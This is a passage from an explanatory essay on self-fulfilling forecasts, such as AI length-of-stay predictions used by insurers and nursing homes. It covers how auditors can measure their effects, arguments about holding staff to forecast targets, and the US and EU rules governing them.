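with a range of about 32% to 40%. The range was 88.5 percentage points wide before the review and is now about eight.

The physicians shouldn't see the forecast, since it might influence them too. They should record separately whether the denial was reasonable given the documents the insurer had that day, and whether the patient in fact qualified for more care. Two physicians should review some of the same files to measure how often they disagree.

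Even a perfect count of wrong denials doesn't measure the forecast's accuracy. Appeals reveal only forecasts that were too short, because nobody appeals when an insurer pays for too many days. To catch errors in both directions, the sample should include stays that ended without a denial. The physicians could estimate the day each patient stopped needing daily skilled care, and the auditor could compare that day with the forecast. The physicians' estimate is much closer than the recorded stay to what would have happened without the forecast, though it isn't quite the same.

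In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs may also see the results of the company's own checks of the tool. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its internal AI Review Board's documents on the review and analysis of nH Predict.

### Recovering a forecast's effect from past predictions

If the institution stored its forecasts, an auditor may be able to estimate how strongly they affected outcomes. The obstacle, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved, is what statisticians call a *lack of overlap*. Most models give the same forecast to patients with the same recorded features, so the records never contain two similar patients with different forecasts.

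Giving the stored forecasts to a second model as an extra input doesn't help. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried this in a simulation without overlap, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast. If raising a forecast by one day really lengthened the stay by half a day, such a model would estimate the effect as a day and a half.

The auditor therefore needs something that changed the forecast without changing the patient.

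Noise is the most useful source, and in the simulations a small amount was enough. Some organizations add random noise to their outputs to protect privacy. Ordinary mistakes can also provide it. In the home that scores how much help patients need, the model forecasts 1.5 days per point. Suppose a nurse enters a 9 for some patients who should have scored 10, and a therapist's notes from the same week reveal the mistake. The model forecasts 13.5 days for these patients instead of 15, although they need just as much care as patients correctly scored 10. If they stay 14.15 days on average and the correctly scored patients stay 15.5, a 1.5-day difference in the forecast has changed the stay by 1.35 days, so the enforcement strength λ is 1.35/1.5 = 0.9.

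The jumps at a cut-off used in earlier sections come from coarse scores, but rounding can create them even when the model's output is precise. If an insurer rounds forecasts to whole days, 16.4 becomes a deadline of day 16 and 16.6 becomes day 17. Patients just either side of 16.5 have nearly the same needs but deadlines a day apart. If their average stays differ by 0.9 days, λ is again 0.9. The auditor needs the unrounded forecasts to make this comparison.

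A change of model can help for the same reason as noise, since similar patients get different forecasts before and after the change, though it isn't one of the three conditions that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyse. Suppose a new model raises the forecast for patients who score 10 from 15 days to 18, and their average stay rises from 15.5 days to 18.2. Then λ = 2.7/3 = 0.9, and the average stay without the forecast would be 20 days, as before.

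This calculation assumes that nothing else changed, and when enforcement is strong, even a small change can cause a large error. If patients arriving after the switch were slightly frailer and needed 21 days instead of 20, they would stay 18.3 days. The auditor would then calculate λ as 0.93 and the earlier patients' need as 22.5 days, which is two and a half days too high. The auditor could check for such a change by comparing the stays of patients whose forecasts were the same under both models, but at λ = 0.9 those stays would lengthen by only a tenth of a day, which is easy to miss.

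All these methods also become less reliable as the auditor moves further from the forecasts patients actually received. Noise of a day or so in the forecasts lets an auditor estimate what a 16-day forecast would have done to someone who got 15, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using such estimates for small changes to a model. To estimate the outcome without any forecast, an auditor has to extrapolate further and assume that staff close the same share of every gap. The auditor can partly avoid this problem if staff only pull stays toward the forecast, because a correct forecast then leaves the stay unchanged. Records in which similar patients received forecasts close to 20 days would therefore be much more informative than records in which they all received about 15.

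The method also treats each patient separately. If forecasting a short stay for one patient frees a bed and a nurse's time for another, the second patient's stay may change too, and the calculation misses that.

### Outcomes that the institution doesn't control

An auditor can also look for harm in outcomes that staff can't adjust to match a forecast. For police forecasts, the auditor could survey residents about whether they have been robbed or burgled, since their answers don't depend on where officers patrolled or what they wrote down. A survey like the one in Bogotá can check forecasts for whole districts, but it would need a very large number of respondents to check squares 150 metres across.

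For nursing homes, candidate outcome measures include death, return to hospital and the ability to wash, dress and walk. Death is the hardest for an insurer to influence. Medicare Advantage insurers have some control over readmissions because they often require advance approval for hospital stays. Going home is the weakest measure. *Community Discharge After Skilled Nursing Facilities Between Medicare Fee-for-Service and Medicare Advantage* (Rivera-Hernandez, Chou and Kumar, 2024) found that 54% of Medicare Advantage patients admitted to nursing homes in 2020 returned to the community and stayed out for 30 days, compared with 43% in traditional Medicare. The higher rate might mean better care, but an insurer can also send people home by refusing to pay.

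Even if patients who leave on day 15 do as well as those who leave on day 20, the 15-day forecast could still have been wrong about how long they would have stayed.

The largest study, *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Roy, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025), finds no harm from shorter stays. It used records of 7.3 million patients who were in hospital in 2015 or 2021. People choose their insurance, so a simple comparison could confuse the insurer's effect with differences in health. To address this, the study used the growth of Medicare Advantage, whose share of enrolment rose from 32% to 46% over those years. It identified 2021 members who resembled people still in traditional Medicare in 2015, and who had therefore probably switched because more plans were available. It then compared the change in this group's outcomes with the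 change among similar people who remained in traditional Medicare.

| Outcome | Change in Medicare Advantage group relative to traditional Medicare |
|---|---|
| Length of nursing-home stay | 6.3 days shorter |
| Return to hospital within 100 days | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Death within 100 days | 0.3 points lower |
| Nursing-home patients whose daily functioning improved | 2.7 points higher |

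This is substantial evidence that many nursing-home stays in traditional Medicare were longer than patients needed, but weaker evidence about holding staff to a forecast. Roy and colleagues couldn't distinguish between plans, and their data end before 2022, the first year for which reporters found NaviHealth's length-of-stay goal. The matching was also imperfect. In the Medicare Advantage group, 44% of the 2015 patients also had Medicaid, compared with 21% of the 2021 patients. The researchers adjusted for this, but some of the improvement could still come from differences between the 2015 and 2021 patients.

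Other studies of Medicare Advantage give mixed results. *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes* (Kumar, Rahman and colleagues, 2018), which Roy and colleagues cite, found that Medicare Advantage members spent 5.1 fewer days in nursing homes after a hip fracture. *Assessment of Differences in Inpatient Rehabilitation Services* (Cao, Nie and colleagues, 2020) found that members' stays in rehabilitation hospitals were about 1% shorter for stroke and hip fracture, with more patients returning to the community and no substantial loss of function. But *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes* (Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2024) found that members who received care at home had fewer visits and were less likely to improve in mobility and self-care. Roy and colleagues found the opposite for home care. Prusynski and colleagues compared different people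 at one time, so their result may partly reflect who chooses Medicare Advantage.

The clearest sign of harm comes from traditional Medicare, where patients pay nothing for the first 20 days in a nursing home and more than $150 a day from day 21. *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) found that more patients left on day 20 than on any other day. An auditor can look for the same pattern around a forecast by subtracting each patient's predicted length of stay from the actual length. A sharp spike at zero, with far fewer patients leaving a day earlier or later, would suggest that the forecast is acting as a deadline, because recovery times rarely match predictions so closely.

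To measure the effect on health, Werner and colleagues studied 291,134 admissions of patients who had already used some of their 20 free days on an earlier stay. Someone who had used eight, for example, would start paying on day 13 of the new stay. Patients who had used more days left sooner, which the researchers attributed to the charge. Each day cut from a stay raised the chance of a return to hospital within 30 days of leaving the nursing home by 0.9 percentage points. The increase was 1.5 points when the 30 days were counted from leaving hospital, but that figure is less reliable because going back to hospital ends a nursing-home stay. The method assumes that the number of free days used is unrelated to health after adjustment for recorded illness, which is debatable because sicker patients may have had longer earlier stays.

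Both findings could be right because they concern different people. Roy and colleagues excluded anyone who had been in a hospital or nursing home, or had received home care, in the previous 100 days. Werner and colleagues studied only people who had recently been in a nursing home, and 29% of them returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 14% of all nursing-home patients. Shortening a first stay by a week may do no harm on average, even if losing a few days of a second stay sends people back to hospital.

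An auditor who obtains the stored forecasts should look first at patients on their second stay in a few months and check whether those with earlier target dates died or returned to hospital more often. The auditor should compare them with patients who had similar needs and got a later date only because of rounding, a data-entry mistake or a new model. Comparing them with everyone who stayed longer would be misleading, because sicker patients tend to stay longer anyway.

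## Deciding whether staff should be held to a forecast, and on what terms

An auditor who establishes that staff held people to a forecast has not yet shown that the staff did anything wrong. Institutions set targets to change what happens. If a clinic expects 60% of local children to come for a vaccination, it may set its nurses a target of 90% and hope the forecast proves wrong. The nursing home used the forecast itself as the target, and that choice needs a separate justification.

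### The case for targets

Nursing homes have a financial reason to keep people longer than necessary. In 2016 Life Care Centers of America, a large nursing-home chain, agreed to pay $145 million to settle claims that it had billed Medicare for unnecessary therapy. The US Justice Department alleged that the company had also tried to prolong patients' stays to continue billing, but the settlement did not prove this allegation. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, argues more generally that paying separately for each service often leads to unnecessary treatment. The large study by Roy and colleagues found shorter stays and no worse outcomes in Medicare Advantage, which suggests that many people could safely go home sooner.

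Staff who rely only on their own judgement may treat similar people differently. One coordinator might keep patients with broken hips for 15 days and another for 18, without either being able to say why. A shared target reduces such differences. A target based on a forecast is also fairer than a flat limit, because it allows more time for people who are likely to recover slowly.

Sometimes meeting a forecast is useful in itself because people have planned around it. If a daughter has booked a week off work starting on the discharge date the home gave her, discharging her mother that day helps them both, even if her mother could have left two days earlier. Delivery firms hold drivers to forecast arrival times for the same reason.

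### Why a forecast makes a poor target

The argument about waste supports having a target, but a forecast may be the wrong number to use. Suppose a home that is paid by the day keeps patients until day 20 when they are ready to leave on day 15. A model trained on its records will correctly forecast 20 days. If the manager turns that forecast into a quota, staff have a reason to keep the next patients for the same five unneeded days. To cut the waste, the manager needs a target of 15 days, which has to come from another source, such as therapists' notes on when patients could manage at home.

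A forecast can perpetuate inadequate care in the same way. If past patients left on day 12 because they had run out of money, the model will forecast short stays for similar patients, including those who can pay.

*Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* uses the example of pneumonia, where a seemingly accurate forecast of low risk can mislead doctors about whom to treat first. In the best-known case, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Those with asthma died less often because hospitals had been treating them intensively. A doctor who gave them less care because of the forecast would have removed the reason for their low risk.

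The second objection is that the institution may offer the resulting accuracy as proof that the target was right. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, observe that "it is difficult to fault a true prediction", and that a run of them seems to reflect well on whoever made them. They argue that a self-fulfilling prediction deserves no such credit. Because it comes true, nobody sees any sign that something went wrong, so nobody corrects the mistake or has to answer for it.

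Suppose a patient's daughter complains that the nursing home discharged her mother too soon, and the manager replies that 98% of patients leave within a day of the forecast. Because staff are held to the forecast, the figure would have been 98% whether the model had forecast 12 days or 18. Stricter enforcement raises the figure, so the manager's answer sounds more convincing as the home becomes less willing to make exceptions.

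#### Wang and colleagues' broader objection

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan (2023) object to a much wider class of systems in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define predictive optimization as making decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of what they will do or what will happen to them. They list seven recurring flaws, several of which apply to a length-of-stay quota. An accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision, because it doesn't compare what would happen under each choice. The data may measure a different outcome from the one people care about, such as days in a nursing home instead of recovery. The people affected also find such decisions hard to contest.

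One argument for holding staff to a forecast is that they would otherwise rely on their own predictions, which may be worse. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues of 56 years of research comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones in mental health. In the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were about 13% more accurate. This is a good reason to show staff a forecast but a weaker reason to penalize them for disagreeing with it, because clinicians are still right in many cases, and a quota removes the evidence that would identify those cases.

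*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg et al., 2015) contrasts deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The first decision needs only a good forecast, since an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, whereas the second depends on whether dancing causes rain. A nursing home that forecasts next month's admissions to decide how many nurses to hire is making the first kind of decision, so it can reasonably judge the model by its accuracy. But a manager who scores staff on matching a forecast gives them an incentive to make it come true, so accuracy is no longer enough to judge the model.

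The word "legitimacy", which appears in Wang and colleagues' subtitle, is also disputed. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that writers on automated decisions often confuse the question of who is entitled to decide with questions about accuracy, fairness or efficiency. If an insurer had promised that clinicians would decide, as UnitedHealthcare did, a patient could have a valid complaint about a target that replaced the clinicians' judgement, even if the target improved the average patient's health.

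### Defending a target by its effects

Full enforcement gives every achievable forecast a recorded error of zero, so the error can't help anyone choose between targets. Suppose a chain of homes randomly assigns patients with broken hips to one of four discharge dates and enforces each one completely:

| Target stay | Recorded error | Can reach the bathroom alone on leaving | Back in hospital within 30 days |
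|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 0 | 55% | 24% |
| 15 days | 0 | 70% | 17% |
| 20 days | 0 | 90% | 12% |
| 25 days | 0 | 91% | 12% |

The column of errors contains no information. The other two columns show that the last five days make almost no difference, while the five before them make a large one. People at the chain have to decide whether that difference justifies the cost, or the delay for somebody waiting for the bed, and defend their decision.

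An institution must therefore defend any quota by its effects on people, never by the forecast's accuracy. If patients who would have stayed 20 days recover just as well after leaving on day 15, then 15 days is a good target even though it was a poor forecast. A target can also be bad when its forecast was right, as in the home that kept everyone five days too long.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reaches a similar position from the statistical side. It treats a deployed model as a change of policy, to be evaluated together with the decisions and outcomes that follow from it. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose questions to ask before anyone builds the model. They borrow the idea of validity from the social sciences, where researchers ask whether a test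 measures what they say it measures. A home that asked this about length of stay would have to explain why leaving on a certain day counts as success.

A 15-day target might help most patients but badly hurt those who live alone. The test's average result could hide that harm, so the home should report results for those patients separately. The home should also count effects on people outside the comparison, including relatives who take over the care.

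### Working rules

Few institutions can run a randomized test of four targets. These rules make a forecast safer to use when evidence about its effects is incomplete, but each has a drawback.

1. Record a professional's own estimate before showing the forecast. If a therapist writes "20 days" and then sees the model's 15, the disagreement is on file even if the patient leaves on day 15. An auditor can later check whether patients whose therapists expected a longer stay did worse. At three minutes each, 400 admissions would take 20 hours a year. The estimates also lose value over time, because therapists who see the model's forecasts every day may start to guess them.

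2. Do not score staff on agreement with the forecast. A manager who wants to reduce waste can instead count the days between a therapist recording that a patient is ready and the patient leaving. Someone who is ready on day 15 and waits until day 19 for a shower seat has four avoidable days, whatever the model forecast. This takes more work than subtracting one date from another, and a home paid by the day could delay recording that patients are ready. Somebody with no stake in the payment should therefore check a sample.

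3. Make overriding the forecast no harder than following it. If agreement takes one click and disagreement takes a form and a call to a supervisor, tired staff will agree. The home can require one line of explanation for both, and review both equally often. The cost is more bad overrides. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, so staff should also learn how their past overrides turned out.

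4. Keep a hold-out group for as long as the model is in use. Forecasts that nobody sees are the only continuing measure of the model's error that enforcement can't improve. Some patients will miss whatever benefit the forecast brings, and a small home may wait years for a clear result.

5. Mark the training data that the model influenced. Each record should include the forecast that staff saw, the model's version, the time they saw it and whether they overrode it. Without these details, a later analyst can't separate enforced stays from others. The marks don't repair the data, though. If a home with 400 admissions a year hides one forecast in ten, it will have only 40 unmarked records from that year, perhaps too few to train a new model.

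6. Name in advance the result that would end the forecast's use. After launch, a manager can explain almost any accuracy figure: a rise means that the model is good, and a fall means that staff are preventing bad outcomes. A home might commit to withdrawing the forecast if the share of patients returning to hospital is six percentage points higher where staff see it. Chance could produce a false alarm or hide real harm unless both groups are large. The commitment should also cover new versions, so that an update like those to Chicago's list can't make a bad result seem out of date.

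The second rule, against scoring staff on agreement with the forecast, is the most important to keep because the other two depend on it. A therapist who expects to be judged by the forecast has a reason to write down something close to it, which undermines the first rule. Scoring agreement also undermines the third, because a short override form won't help someone whose bonus depends on not using it.

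A delivery firm can reasonably break the second rule if customers value punctuality and a late parcel harms nobody. In medical care and policing, an institution should break it only if a controlled comparison has shown that people do at least as well under the quota, and staff can depart from the quota without penalty when someone needs something different.

### What the law requires in December 2026

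*We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) argues that predictions that influence their outcomes create new responsibilities for developers, users and regulators, and that AI ethics research has paid them little attention compared with bias. The law has a similar gap, since most relevant rules require a qualified person to make or check the decision, and few cover how an institution scores or pays that person.

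| Rule | Applies from | Does a person have to decide or be able to override? | Does it restrict how staff are scored or paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage coverage rule | January 2024 | Yes, a clinician must review medical denials | No |
| California's SB 1120 | January 2025 | Yes, a clinician must decide medical necessity | No |
| Medicaid managed-care rule on reviewers' pay | Early 2000s | Covered by other rules | Yes |
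| WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare | January 2026 | Yes, a clinician must review refusals | No, and it pays contractors for refusals that stand |
| EU ban on some individual crime predictions | February 2025 | It bans the system outright | No |
| EU duties on oversight and feedback loops | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, a person must be able to override | No |

#### Medicare Advantage

Under a rule CMS issued in April 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and physicians' recommendations. Guidance from February 2024 applies the rule to length-of-stay forecasts. An insurer may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end nursing-home coverage on that prediction alone and must reassess the patient first.

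This protection would have given Frances Walter a strong argument in 2019. But it regulates the basis of the final decision, so it would not stop an insurer from holding coordinators to a goal like NaviHealth's 1%.

The Senate subcommittee that investigated Medicare Advantage denials came closer to addressing the problem in its October 2024 recommendations, though they don't bind insurers. It urged CMS to collect denial data for each type of service, audit insurers whose denial rates rise sharply, and expand its rules to keep predictive technology from unduly influencing human reviewers. A performance goal tied to a forecast is an obvious source of such influence.

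Regulators already restrict how insurers reward reviewers in other American programmes. In Medicaid managed care, states' contracts with insurers must bar them from paying reviewers in ways that reward denying, limiting or ending medically necessary services. A federal rule for most private health plans similarly bars insurers from basing a reviewer's pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely they are to support denials. An insurer might argue that a length-of-stay goal only encourages staff to end *unnecessary* days, but a regulator could test that claim only with evidence about patients' needs that did not come from the forecast.

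#### California and other states

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision. AI tools that assist with it may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators must be able to inspect them.

The law also requires insurers to review a tool's performance periodically and revise it to make it as accurate and reliable as possible. That requirement could do harm when staff are held to the forecast. The insurer's data would show almost no error, and any revision based on them might shorten the forecast further, as in the earlier example where payment could only cut stays short.

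Texas and Arizona have since passed related laws about who decides whether to deny care. Texas prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of an adverse decision, and since July 2026 Arizona has required medical directors to exercise independent judgement when they deny care. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would not protect a Californian whose Medicare Advantage insurer used nH Predict.

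Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, call for more transparency about how AI tools approve or deny claims. The most useful disclosure for an auditor would cover both the software and the performance goals of the staff who use it.

#### WISeR

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is a six-state pilot that began in January 2026. For certain services, such as steroid injections for back pain, doctors in traditional Medicare must either request approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. Private contractors review the requests and claims, and CMS encourages them to use AI. Nobody scores the contractors on matching a forecast, but the pilot shows what can happen when the law requires a human to sign off on decisions and contractors are paid for denials.

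A contractor earns money only when it refuses a request and the refusal stands. CMS takes the average Medicare spending for that service in the area, subtracts a discount for the refusals that happened before WISeR, and pays the contractor 25% of the rest. A quality score can reduce the payment by up to 10%. If the average is $1,000 and the discount is 4%, the contractor earns $240 for a refusal, or $216 with the lowest quality score.

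The quality penalty is too small to cancel the incentive to refuse. Suppose a contractor with the top score earns $240,000 from 1,000 refusals that stand. With the lowest score, it would earn as much if another 112 refusals stood. However, CMS has stronger sanctions, including withholding payment or removing a contractor from the pilot.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several other safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria. Contractors lose the payment for a refusal if the doctor successfully resubmits the request or wins an appeal. They are paid only once per patient for a given service and must pay for reviewing resubmissions themselves, so a careless refusal can lose them money.

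The audits are a better check than a forecast's recorded error because they compare decisions with an outside standard. But the payment formula still treats any refusal that nobody overturned as correct. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal only about one denial in nine, and if WISeR is similar, most wrong refusals will earn the full amount. CMS also acknowledges in the participant guide that nobody knows what Medicare would have paid for a given request without WISeR, so it uses the average instead.

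Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports the best early evidence on the pilot's effects. Researchers compared health records from the pilot states with trends elsewhere. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected, and use of the other services was nearly 20% lower. The gap was largest in the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Until the study can show which, the drop doesn't count for or against the pilot under the test of effects on people.

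Delays may explain some of the early drop. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six contractors over problems such as backlogs and incomplete paperwork. In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the contractor was supposed to decide within three. CMS also questioned the pattern of denials in Washington. In a survey of 16 hospitals there, procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. Two contractors blamed a rushed start or technical faults for their problems.

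Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that records from the pilot show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Cohen writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that sued to obtain the records. The letters Hanson describes do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expects the pilot's first-year impact to be modest. Most of the spending the pilot covers is on skin substitutes for wounds. That spending is growing largely because prices are rising, and advance approval doesn't directly affect prices.

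The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR in effect transfers authority over some payment decisions to the contractors. The pilot is due to run through 2031. The temporary spending law that left it running expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents in Congress could use the next spending bill to stop it.

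#### The EU AI Act

The Act's ban on individual crime prediction has applied since February 2, 2025. It covers systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime, but exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A European force with a list like Pasco County's might argue that its analysts chose the names by hand and that arrests are objective facts, though that argument would be weak if the arrests resulted from being on the list. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts for places, because they don't assess individuals.

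In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some tools in policing, public services and employment. The duties apply from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool intended to evaluate workers' performance can be high-risk, so scoring staff against a forecast might bring a system under these duties, which would regulate the system but not forbid the quota.

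According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of systems that keep learning after launch must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can shift the data a model receives away from the data used to train it. The duty doesn't apply if a nursing home never retrains its model, even though the recorded outcomes are just as misleading when staff enforce every forecast.

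The same article requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If that figure comes from homes where managers enforced the forecast, the next buyer will receive an inflated number. The declared figure should therefore come from forecasts that staff did not see.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the duty of human oversight. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. This supports the rule about overrides, but the article doesn't cover what happens to an employee who uses that power often. For example, a nurse's manager could still count how often she overrides the system.

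*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that lead people to over-rely on a system. Staff targets are one of those conditions. The researcher Johannes Walter, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

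Many existing systems will also be exempt from the high-risk duties for some time. A system already in use when the duties begin must comply only after a significant change to its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private institution that strictly enforces its forecasts may see no reason to make such a change, since its own data will show almost no errors to correct.
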